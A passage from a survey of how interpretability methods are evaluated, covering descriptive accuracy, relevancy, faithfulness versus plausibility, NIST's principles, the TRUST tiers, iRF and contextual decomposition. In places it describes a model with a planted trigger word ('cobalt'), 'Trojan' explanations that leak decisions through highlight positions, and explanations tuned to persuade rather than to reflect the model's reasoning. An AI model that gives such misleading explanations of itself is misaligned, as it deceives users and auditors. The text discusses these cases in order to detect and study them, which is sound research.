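Given these results and Rudin's, an analyst with meaningful features and plenty of data should try a simple model before assuming that it will predict worse. We can't infer from them how common the trade-off is, because the problems weren't a representative sample and much of the evidence came from researchers who develop interpretable methods.

### When a shorter account describes the model less well

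Descriptive accuracy can also conflict with relevancy. A busy reader may need a short account, but shortening it usually means leaving out part of what the model learned. This does little harm if the omitted parts are small or don't bear on the reader's question, but it can do a lot if they cancel out the parts that remain.

The work of Wu and colleagues contains an example, even though they designed their method around the three criteria. Their model estimates the effect of a treatment on patient x as

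τ(x) = Σ βₘ τₘ rₘ(x).

Here rₘ(x) is 1 if the patient satisfies rule m and 0 otherwise, τₘ is the average effect in the subgroup that the rule defines, and βₘ is a weight. Wu and colleagues chose this form for its relevancy to doctors, who already use rules in clinical guidelines. A doctor may also need an estimate of the effect for a patient who belongs to several subgroups with different average effects, and the sum provides one.

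They assessed predictive accuracy by comparing their method's errors with those of other methods, first in the simulations and then on the records of 2,554 patients with a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. On the patient records, all the methods had similar accuracy.

Wu and colleagues added two analyses, which they present as ways to increase descriptive accuracy. One tests whether the model's estimates differ significantly between patients who satisfy a rule and patients who don't. The other removes each condition from a rule in turn to see whether it contributes to that difference. Neither gives a score for descriptive accuracy, and a rule with little weight in the model could pass the first test if the patients who satisfy it also tend to satisfy a more influential rule. The evidence for relevancy is also indirect. Wu and colleagues point out that the rules rely heavily on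 age and body mass index, which earlier medical studies had found important, but they don't report an experiment with doctors.

The two analyses also shorten the list of rules that people read, while the model goes on using every rule with a nonzero weight. For the heart patients, Wu and colleagues print the eight most influential rules from one randomly chosen set. The model compares closing the hole through a catheter with closing it by minor surgery, and the outcome is the number of days spent out of hospital within a year. A nine-year-old could satisfy exactly the first four of the eight rules, which together change the catheter's estimated advantage by

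349.44 − 323.34 + 303.11 − 302.33 = 26.88 days.

A doctor who saw only the first three rules would get 329 days. The actual averages were 360 days for the catheter patients and 352 for the surgical patients, a difference of 8 days, so even 27 days looks too large, and rules outside the printed eight may cancel some of it. Each printed rule is a correct term of the model, but the sum of only some of the rules can be far from the model's total. For a doctor choosing a treatment, the model's total for the patient would be shorter and more accurate than the list.

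### The rule for judging improvements

Murdoch and colleagues count a new interpretation method as an improvement if it improves at least one criterion "without unduly harming the others". This rule settles easy cases. If two methods interpret the same model for the same audience and are equally relevant, the one that describes the model more accurately is better. The rule also gives researchers a reason to check whether a new method does worse on the other criteria.

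When each method is better on a different criterion, whether one counts as an improvement on the other depends on the word "unduly", which Murdoch and colleagues don't define. Suppose a loss of two points is acceptable. If method A scores 80 for both predictive and descriptive accuracy, and method B scores 82 for predictive accuracy and 78 for descriptive accuracy, each counts as an improvement on the other. Acceptable losses can also add up. If each new method gains one point of predictive accuracy and loses two of descriptive accuracy, ten successive improvements reduce descriptive accuracy from 80 to 60.

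These examples assume exact scores, although descriptive accuracy and relevancy are hard to measure. Even with exact scores, ranking the methods would require relative weights for the criteria, like λ in Rudin's formula. The right weights depend on the use, so an auditor and a forecaster could reasonably rank the same two methods in opposite orders. With 5,000 individuals, Wu and colleagues' rules were easier to read than a causal forest but less accurate. Whether that loss of accuracy was acceptable depends on how much doctors would gain from being able to read the rules.

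## Faithfulness and plausibility compared with the three criteria

Researchers who work on language models usually judge explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. In the natural language processing (NLP) paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use definitions from earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They complained that many researchers confused the two properties and that most papers didn't specify which one they were evaluating.

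An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Suppose developers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on reasons that people wrote for their own decisions. The generator will produce convincing reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to how the classifier works.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case. An unconvincing explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

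### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, only a variety of tests, which they traced to three assumptions. They stated the assumptions so that others could dispute them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this reasoning to test explanations based on attention weights, by training models that imitated another model's predictions but produced different explanations. The assumption fails for two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by adding them one at a time and the other by calculating n(n + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but a faithful explanation of one would be false of the other.

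According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who rely on it change an input slightly and mark down an explanation method if the explanation changes a lot while the decision stays the same. This test can penalize a faithful method. For example, a lender's model might add one fixed penalty if an applicant's credit history is shorter than five years or if the applicant uses more than half of the available credit. One applicant has a history of 4.9 years and uses 49% of the credit, and another has a history of 5.1 years and uses 51%. They are almost identical and get the same penalty, but for different reasons, so a faithful method has to explain the two decisions differently.

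The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps, comprehensiveness (which deletes the highest-scoring words) and sufficiency (which keeps only those words) all depend on it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a case that violates it. A short credit history and high use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Giving each factor 4 points would count the effect twice. Giving each 2 points would suggest that correcting one factor removes half the effect, when it would remove all of it.

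A failed test is therefore evidence against an explanation only if the assumption behind the test holds for the model. For the lender's fixed penalty, a test based on the prediction assumption would reject the correct explanations.

### Why human judgement should stay out of the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful. They argue that people cannot tell, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against comparing explanations with reference answers written by people. Such answers reflect what the model ought to do, so a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction would score badly.

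They also reject tests that measure how well people perform a task with the help of explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The highlights would have no descriptive accuracy, because they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, but they would still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer.

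People can sometimes judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they can know one fact about a model without understanding the rest of it. For example, a researcher who has trained a model to respond to a trigger word knows that an explanation is wrong if it attributes the response to some other word. The argument that people cannot judge faithfulness works better as an argument against judging an explanation by how reasonable it looks.

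Jacovi and Goldberg mention a test that involves people, called forward simulation, which they take from Doshi-Velez and Kim. Participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. The researcher compares their predictions with the real outputs, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. It still partly reflects what the participants know and how easily they could have guessed the output without the explanation.

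Jacovi and Goldberg ask that models whose designers call them inherently interpretable pass the same tests as post hoc methods. Researchers had described attention mechanisms as inherently interpretable before later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against taking Rudin's argument for interpretable models at face value.

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) evaluates faithfulness and plausibility separately. It examines Cedar, a system that cites values from a patient's record as evidence for its predictions. The researchers tested faithfulness by hiding parts of the record and running the prediction again, while experts read and judged the explanations. The researchers also checked whether each cited value matched the record. A match rules out an invented value, but only the tests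 with hidden data can indicate whether the value influenced the prediction.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers often treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and used a counterexample to show that a method lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail, and they call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An interpretation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will differ from that process on some inputs.

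They ask for measures that show when an interpretation method is faithful enough to use. A method might be faithful enough for models that judge the sentiment of film reviews but not for models that answer questions, or reliable only for some inputs. They leave the design of such measures to future work.

Partial explanations can be exactly true, so neither the argument against strict faithfulness nor Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to them. But a graded standard makes sense for methods that produce thousands of explanations, and Murdoch and colleagues had already defined descriptive accuracy as a degree.

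*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) takes this approach, using a simple proxy model to imitate DR-CAML, a neural network that assigns medical codes, and measuring how closely their outputs agree. The proxy did much better than a logistic regression on every measure of agreement. According to the paper, no post hoc method can be perfectly faithful, but these measurements are meant to help people decide whether the proxy is "faithful enough" for a particular application.

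### How the terms correspond

Faithfulness is close to descriptive accuracy, which Jacovi and Goldberg list as another name for it. But a faithful explanation has to match the model's reasoning process, while a descriptively accurate one has to match the relationships the model has learned, which could mean only how its outputs depend on its inputs. The formula n(n + 1)/2 describes that dependence for both adding programs, but it is faithful to the process of only one.

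Murdoch and colleagues also use "faithful", but more broadly, writing that an interpretation should be "faithful to the underlying process the practitioner is trying to understand". If an agronomist is trying to understand how a crop grows, the interpretation needs both predictive and descriptive accuracy. A correct description of a bad crop model is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense but not in this broader sense, because the model itself misrepresents how the crop grows.

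In research on hallucination, the production of false or unsupported text by language models, faithfulness can also mean faithfulness to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers often confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. For example, a summary may follow a document closely without revealing anything about how the model wrote the summary.

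An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and relevant if it gives an audience insight into the question they are asking, so it can be one without the other. A doctor may be convinced that a model assigns a patient a higher risk because he is old, but learn nothing from it. The snow behind the huskies was an implausible reason for calling an animal a wolf, but it was highly relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust the classifier. Sun's term "utility" is the closest match to relevancy.

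Later writers have also changed the definition of plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning and understanding. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. An auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a model might find a strange explanation plausible under the second definition but not the first.

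Neither faithfulness nor plausibility corresponds to predictive accuracy. Someone who uses an explanation to learn about the world needs that criterion, though an auditor does not. The criterion also matters when an explanation replaces the model. If a hospital used the proxy for medical codes instead of DR-CAML, it would need to know how well the proxy predicted the correct codes, not how closely it agreed with DR-CAML.

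The table applies all these terms to four imagined explanations.

| Explanation | Faithful to the model? | Plausible? | Relevant? | Does the model fit the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model approves any application that contains the word 'cobalt'", said of a model with this planted trigger | Yes | No, it seems an absurd reason | Yes, to an auditor looking for tampering | Possibly, on ordinary applications |
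| Fluent but false reasons from a generator trained on human explanations | No | Yes | Not to someone asking how the model decided | Either way |
| A complete list of a network's weights, sent to a refused applicant | Yes | No, the applicant cannot follow it | No | Either way |
| "One more unit of fertilizer adds 0.5 units to the predicted yield", when it really adds 2.0 | Yes | Yes, to a reader who doesn't know the real effect | To someone checking the model, but not to a farmer | No |

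Researchers who scored these explanations by plausibility alone would reject the warning about the trigger and accept the false reasons. If they also scored faithfulness, they would catch the false reasons, but they would still give the warning and the list of weights the same marks, since both are faithful and implausible, and they would need relevancy to tell the two apart. The statement about fertilizer is both faithful and plausible, and only a check of predictive accuracy shows that a farmer shouldn't rely on it.

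### Faithful explanations that people misread

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that even faithfulness and plausibility together do not describe a good explanation. They study classifiers with two parts. A selector m_s chooses words from a text x, and a predictor m_p sees only those words and makes the decision. If h is the selector's choice, then

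h = m_s(x), and the decision is m_p(h ⊙ x),

where h ⊙ x is the text with all other words removed. Researchers had accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else.

But the selector may already have classified the text. It could, for example, highlight the beginning of a review when it classifies the review as positive and the end when it classifies it as negative. The predictor could then get the answer from the position of the highlight, without using the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because it carries information in a way that readers don't expect.

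Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a classifier's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For one method on film reviews, the network scored 69.1, where random guessing would score 50. For three methods on news articles in four categories, it scored between 35.4 and 42.4, where random guessing would score 25. On a dataset of medical trial reports, one method gave a result no better than random guessing. These results show that the pattern often carries information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they don't prove that the predictors used it. Positive and negative reviews might express their opinions in different places.

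A selector can also highlight a plausible reason for a prediction instead of the real one. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review of a film about the history of Iran, whose writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its developers trained it to highlight the kind of words that people highlight. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which classifies the review as negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive.

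The highlight is faithful in the sense that the predictor saw only "disappointed". But readers will assume that this word was the reason for the verdict, which is false of the system as a whole. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a mismatch between causal attribution, an account of the steps that led to the decision, and social attribution, the purpose or intention that people read into those steps. They call an explanation aligned if the system behaves as readers of the explanation will assume.

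Their remedy is to let the predictor decide from the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same decision on their own, so that

m_p(h ⊙ x) = m_p(x).

Readers can now take the highlight as evidence that supports the decision, and the classifier doesn't lose accuracy by ignoring part of the text. But the check allows the highlight to omit text that the predictor considered. If "disappointed" alone also produces a negative verdict, the selector may highlight it and leave out "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept such omissions.

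To make the evidence more informative, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model chose one class instead of another. In one example, a model wrongly classified a business story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. It chose the right category when it saw only the body of the story, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to make it choose the wrong one. A developer could use this to look for the fault, although they illustrate the method only with examples and do not test it with users.

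### Whether plausibility is a legitimate aim

Jacovi and Goldberg do not think developers should prevent these failures by making explanations more plausible. In the follow-up paper, they describe plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. People sometimes explain their actions to justify themselves, but someone who asks for an explanation of a model's decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it is right. A developer who optimizes explanations for plausibility therefore works against that person's interest whenever the model is wrong. They consider this an ethical problem and compare it to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

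Others consider plausibility a reasonable aim. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) observes that the most likely causes of an event are often not the ones people find most useful in an explanation. He argues that if the goal is to build trust, qualities such as simplicity may matter at least as much as likelihood, because they help people understand and accept the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, includes plausibility among its desired properties for similar reasons.

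*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users could not understand technical explanations even when they were correct, and asked for concrete examples connected to their work in care. The paper suggests that explanations drawing on knowledge of the field may serve such users better, even if they correspond less strictly to the algorithm. One expert it quotes pointed out that a language model can add true information that played no part in the original classification. Another warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in critical medical applications.

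Much of this is an argument for making explanations easier to understand, which relevancy already covers. Understanding an explanation is different from accepting it, and a reader who understands a good explanation of a bad decision should reject the decision. Explanations that describe the subject matter instead of the model also have a legitimate use. A nurse may want to know why a treatment is usually safe, whether or not the software used that fact. Such an explanation can be true and useful as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the software's recommendation.

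*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that plausibility is also a misleading measure, because researchers compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. If a model relies on the background of a photograph, an explanation that wrongly marks the object will score better than a faithful one.

Many studies measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a single one written by a person, which is a doubtful measure even of what convinces people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that people explain the same decision in different ways, especially when the task is subjective, and that what they find plausible depends on their expertise. It recommends accepting several valid explanations and choosing judges who resemble the intended readers.

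*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a scheme for grading written explanations, lowers the grade if the evaluator finds the evidence implausible, though it cites the warning that rewarding plausibility may encourage deception. This penalty is reasonable for grading an argument, since the scheme doesn't claim to measure whether the explanation is true.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses another set of terms. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should follow these principles:

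- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

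Explanation accuracy corresponds to descriptive accuracy and faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, whether the system's judgement is correct. A system may therefore explain a wrong decision accurately or a right one inaccurately. None of their principles requires explanations to be convincing.

The meaningful principle is closer to relevancy, since Phillips and colleagues say that what counts as meaningful depends on the audience and the purpose. They also say that making an explanation meaningful can conflict with making it accurate. A neuroscientist would give a colleague the technical details of a finding but simplify it for a student, and NIST's principle of explanation accuracy allows for such differences in detail. However, understanding an explanation is a weaker requirement than gaining insight from it. The doctor who already knows that age raises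 the risk of death would understand the model's explanation but gain no insight from it.

The knowledge-limits principle partly covers what faithfulness and plausibility leave out. If a user gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, the system should report that it cannot find a bird. This protects people from some unreliable predictions and the explanations of them. But a model can be confident and wrong on the kind of case it was designed for, so people still need to check its predictive accuracy.

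### Recent changes to the definition of faithfulness

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace the general idea of a "true reasoning process" with something researchers can test. Language models' explanations often mention concepts in the question, such as a patient's symptoms. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies influenced the answer with those that actually did. To measure a concept's actual influence, the method uses a second language model to rewrite the question with only that concept changed, then estimates the effect on the answer. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful because it leaves out an influential concept, even if everything it mentions did affect the answer.

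*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. It resembles forward simulation, and it doesn't depend on whether the explanation seems reasonable. But it tests the observer's knowledge of the model's behaviour more than of its reasoning. An explanation of either of the two adding programs would pass even if it described the other program's method, because the observer could still predict every answer.

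*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. One of them, called agreement, requires an attribution's scores to predict, to within a tolerance ξ, the effects of a chosen family of changes to the model or its input, such as replacing words in the input or altering a variable inside the model that represents a concept. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked. Because the result depends on the chosen changes, a claim that an explanation is faithful needs to specify them.

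Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn about tests that check only how much information an explanation contains. In the method they criticize, one network describes a language model's internal state in English and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. A close reconstruction shows that the description identifies the state but not that it is true, just as a cloakroom ticket can identify a coat without describing it. Šekrst and Geld prefer tests in which researchers alter the internal state and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

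Shanklin and colleagues argue that so many definitions of faithfulness coexist because a faithful explanation is one that makes an accurate claim about the model, but it is often unclear what an explanation claims. A highlighted word, for example, may mean that the decision depended on that word or that the word was enough for the decision. If either of two words would have been enough on its own, highlighting one of them is accurate in the second sense but not in the first.

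They write a test of faithfulness for an explanation e of a model's output on input x as

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here, s is the model's score for the output, and ν determines which altered inputs ω the test compares with the original. The rule ℓ assigns a mark to the model's response to each alteration, and A combines the marks, usually by averaging. The researchers rewrite eight existing tests in this form and show that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

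Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests share one idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently. They reach this conclusion partly because they include only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. Someone who wants an explanation to describe the model's internal steps may have a different idea of faithfulness.

They apply their analysis to letters refusing credit. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's input features.

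The applicant's short credit history and high use of credit together add 4 points. If missed payments add another 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, the Shapley values for those two factors are also 3 and 2.5, while the credit history and the use of credit get 2 each. A letter with two reasons would therefore name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

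Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues find good reason to compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the letter should show where the application fell short. They find no rule in the law or the letter's purposes that settles how to treat joint effects. The lender has to choose what to claim in the letter before anyone can test whether it is faithful, and that choice depends partly on what the applicant needs to know.

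## How the Berkeley researchers apply the criteria to language models

Murdoch and colleagues wrote mainly about models that return a number or a category, such as a patient's risk of a stroke. Language models return text, and they can also write explanations of things such as datasets and other models. Chandan Singh and Bin Yu, who wrote the 2019 paper with three others, have since extended its ideas to language models with new co-authors.

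### The 2019 definition restated

*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) restates the 2019 definition of interpretability for language models with little change. The knowledge extracted from a model may still concern relationships in the data or in the model, and its relevance still depends on the problem and the audience. For example, a programmer may need an explanation that helps fit generated code into a larger program, while someone reading a generated diagnosis may need to know whether to trust it.

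The Berkeley researchers apply the definition both to explaining a language model and to using one to explain a dataset. In the second use, the language model is part of the interpretation method rather than the model being interpreted. Singh and colleagues describe work in which a language model describes in words the patterns in the curves of a generalized additive model, the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. The language model's own test scores don't establish predictive accuracy, which here concerns how well the additive model fits the data, or descriptive accuracy, which concerns whether the sentences match the curves.

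The language model picked out surprising features of the curves largely by using prior knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge could help it flag as surprising a curve that shows asthma lowering the risk of death. It could also lead the language model to describe the curve this knowledge suggests instead of the one it was given, so an analyst should compare the description with the curve.

Another method, iPrompt, explains a dataset with a short prompt instead of an additive model. It searches for a prompt that describes the pattern in the data and checks that a language model given this prompt predicts the data accurately. For example, if each row contains two numbers and the larger of the two, the prompt "give the larger number" would produce correct predictions, while "add the numbers" would not. The analyst can therefore measure the predictive accuracy of the explanation itself. A vague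 prompt might still pass this check if the language model guessed the rest of the pattern.

Singh and colleagues think the best way to evaluate an interpretation is to test whether it improves an outcome when people use it in a real setting. They consider people's ratings of explanations much less useful. For automatic tests, they suggest checking whether a description of part of a model can be used to simulate that part's behaviour. A second language model can do the simulating, but they warn that language models may grade their own outputs too generously. They also note that a small change in a prompt's wording can completely change the output. Even a convincing explanation fails the requirement of stability if it depends on such a change.

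### What predictive accuracy means for open-ended text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, so the most direct measure of its fit is how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. This measures how well the model has learned what people write, which may differ from what is true. A model that has learned a common medical myth from web pages predicts such pages well but is wrong about the medicine. An analyst who wants to learn from the model has to decide whether the interpretation is supposed to be about what people write or about what is true.

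The analyst also has to choose a task, because the same model may summarize medical reports well but calculate doses badly. The population matters too, because exam questions are usually complete and clearly worded, while patients may leave out symptoms or describe them in unexpected ways. An exam score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model answers patients. A letter or summary may have many good versions, so its score depends on the grader's judgement.

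Even a good score on the right task may not support an interpretation's claim. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, which are given to the model with each question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly with the articles and 50 without them. At least 30 of the correct answers depended on the articles, but the model may have produced the other 50 from memory. The score of 80 therefore doesn't show how often the model combined facts from the articles, which is the behaviour the benchmark is supposed to test. Changing a fact in one article and checking whether the answer changes would test this more directly.

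An audit of a wrong answer does not require predictive accuracy. But a researcher who claims that "the model reached the correct answer by combining these facts" is making a claim partly about the world, and has to check both that the answer is correct and that the model combined those facts to reach it.

### The five tiers of TRUST

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, build a grading scheme on the three criteria. They want people to be able to contest an AI system's decisions and its design, and they argue that an unreliable interpretation method makes this harder by giving a false picture of the system's reasoning. Their scheme, called TRUST, has five tiers:

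- **Task-Aligned PDR Foundations.** The method must satisfy the three criteria for a particular task and audience.
- **Rigorous Epistemic Grounding.** Independent experts, or another trusted source of knowledge, must provide a check on the output. Reviewers should see it in a familiar form and in manageable amounts, preferably without knowing which items are controls that they ought to reject.
- **Unifying Semantic Understanding.** Similar inputs must produce similar interpretations, and different groups must take them to mean the same thing. "Bias", for example, may mean a systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator.
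- **Scope Transferability.** The method must work beyond its original dataset, ideally on dozens of varied tasks, and recover known answers in controlled settings.
- **Targeted Prospective Validation.** The interpretation must lead to a new experiment or intervention that confirms it.

Sanchez and Yu ask for several measures of predictive accuracy beyond an average score, such as the worst-case error and the share of positive cases the model detects, with separate results for important groups. The right measures depend on the task.

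The Berkeley researchers use the three criteria to grade four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) look for interactions in biological data. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) traces contributions through a network. SPEX finds groups of inputs that jointly affect a model's output. Generative causal testing (GCT) uses language models to propose and test hypotheses about the brain.

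| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDR foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Epistemic grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Semantic understanding | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| Transferability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Prospective validation | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

Sanchez and Yu say each tier requires stronger independent evidence than the one before. However, GCT gets a higher grade for prospective validation ("robust") than for the four tiers before it ("partial").

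### Iterative random forests

The model case for TRUST is iRF, a modified random forest that Yu and Kumbier used as an example in 2019. iRF begins with an ordinary random forest and calculates how important each feature is. It then trains a new forest in which important features are more likely to appear in the trees, and repeats the process. If two features often occur on the same path through a tree, iRF treats them as a possible interaction. It repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data and keeps the interactions that persist.

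In a study of how human cells splice RNA, iRF was easier to interpret than an ordinary random forest and somewhat better at prediction. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve on test data from 0.44 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 1. Precision is the share of predicted positives that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. In the study of fruit flies, iRF only matched the predictive accuracy of ordinary random forests.

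In the fruit-fly result, published experiments supported 80% of 20 pairwise interactions. Sanchez and Yu count this result under both epistemic grounding and prospective validation. It belongs more clearly under grounding, because nobody designed those earlier experiments to test the interpretation.

A study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, provides better evidence. A version of iRF for weak signals predicted the mass of the heart's left ventricle from genetic variants, which had more than a billion candidate interactions. Biologists reviewed the method's top results mixed with controls, such as random interactions, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed 4 of 5 suggested genes and gene interactions.

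These experiments could have shown the method to be wrong, so they were a much harder test than producing a plausible list of genes. But the researchers tested only five of the method's suggestions. If those were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate would run from about 28% to over 99%. They probably chose the suggestions they found most promising, so the rate for the others could be lower.

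### Contextual decomposition on pathology reports

Contextual decomposition divides each intermediate result in a network into two parts. One part, β, comes from the inputs of interest, and the other, γ, contains everything else. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes the version for older kinds of network. If gᵢ(x) is the activity of layer i on input x, the parts must satisfy

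βᵢ + γᵢ = gᵢ(x)

at every layer. The final β is the score for the chosen inputs. Because an analyst can choose a whole phrase, the method can score "not good" as a unit instead of adding up separate scores for "not" and "good".

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, extended the method to transformers, the type of network that most language models use. Much of a transformer consists of linear steps, which multiply their input by weights W and add a constant b. For these steps they use the rule

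β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|),

and the same rule for γ′ with β and γ exchanged. The constant is thus divided in proportion to the size of the two parts. With W = 2, b = 1, β = 3 and γ = 1, the full output is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. The relevant part is 6 + 0.75 = 6.75, and the rest is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25.

Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between words, multiplies two such sums together, which produces mixed products of relevant and irrelevant parts. Hsu and colleagues assign all of these to γ. The two parts still add up exactly to the network's activity, but they would also do so under another rule that gave different scores, so an exact sum is not enough to establish descriptive accuracy.

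The algorithm searches for a circuit, a set of internal parts that supposedly carries out a task, by working backward from the output. It scores each attention head, a small unit that moves information between positions in the text, by its contribution to the output. It keeps the highest-scoring heads, looks for earlier heads that contribute to those, and continues level by level.

In an early version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues applied this to BERT, a small language model, after training it to read the primary Gleason score from pathology reports. The score helps doctors judge how a prostate cancer is likely to develop. The researchers had 2,907 reports, and the model classified them with an accuracy of 85.8%. They measured how much of the model's output a circuit preserved as

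average of C(x) / M(x) × 100%,

where M(x) is the full model's score for the correct class and C(x) is the circuit's score for the same class. They compared CD-T with path patching, an earlier method that replaces activity along particular routes through the network.

| Circuit | Attention heads | Share of the model's score preserved |
|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% |
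| Random heads | 30 | 1.26% |
| Random heads | 18 | 1.08% |

Both methods clearly found heads that matter for the task. But the CD-T circuit leaves out more than half of the model's score, so it is far from complete. Its advantage over path patching is also hard to interpret because the CD-T circuit contains more heads. CD-T took only about half as long as path patching to build each level, though. We can't tell from this measure how many reports the circuit would classify correctly, because that also depends on the scores of the wrong classes.

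The researchers then found that heads near the output attended mostly to words and symbols that often surround the score, such as "grade", "pattern" and "+", while heads in earlier layers attended to the digits 3, 4 and 5. This suggests that the model finds where the pathologist wrote the score and extracts it. That might reassure an engineer, but a urologist who wanted a medical reason for the classification would learn little from a list of attention heads. Sanchez and Yu lower the method's grades in three tiers for this reason.

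They also write that expert urologists reviewed the output and that it helped them tell better models from worse ones. The paper itself describes no such review, although two of its authors work in a urology department. Hsu and colleagues asked eleven graduate students with research experience in machine learning to pick the better of two models, using film reviews and news articles. CD-T helped the students more than LIME or SHAP did, and with those two methods they did no better than chance. On the news articles, Integrated Gradients worked better than CD-T. None of this shows whether doctors can use the explanations of pathology reports.

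A later version of the paper tests the method on three standard tasks for which other researchers had identified circuits by hand. Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T ranked the heads in those circuits above other heads 97% of the time on average, and that it ran in seconds, while an earlier method took hours. On a task that requires a year later than the one in the sentence, GPT-2 gave a suitable year 99.2% of the time, and the CD-T circuit alone did so 98.1% of the time. The circuit for a task about documenting computer code preserved much less of the model's behaviour, giving the right answer in only 57% of the cases that the full model got right.

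### SPEX and ProxySPEX

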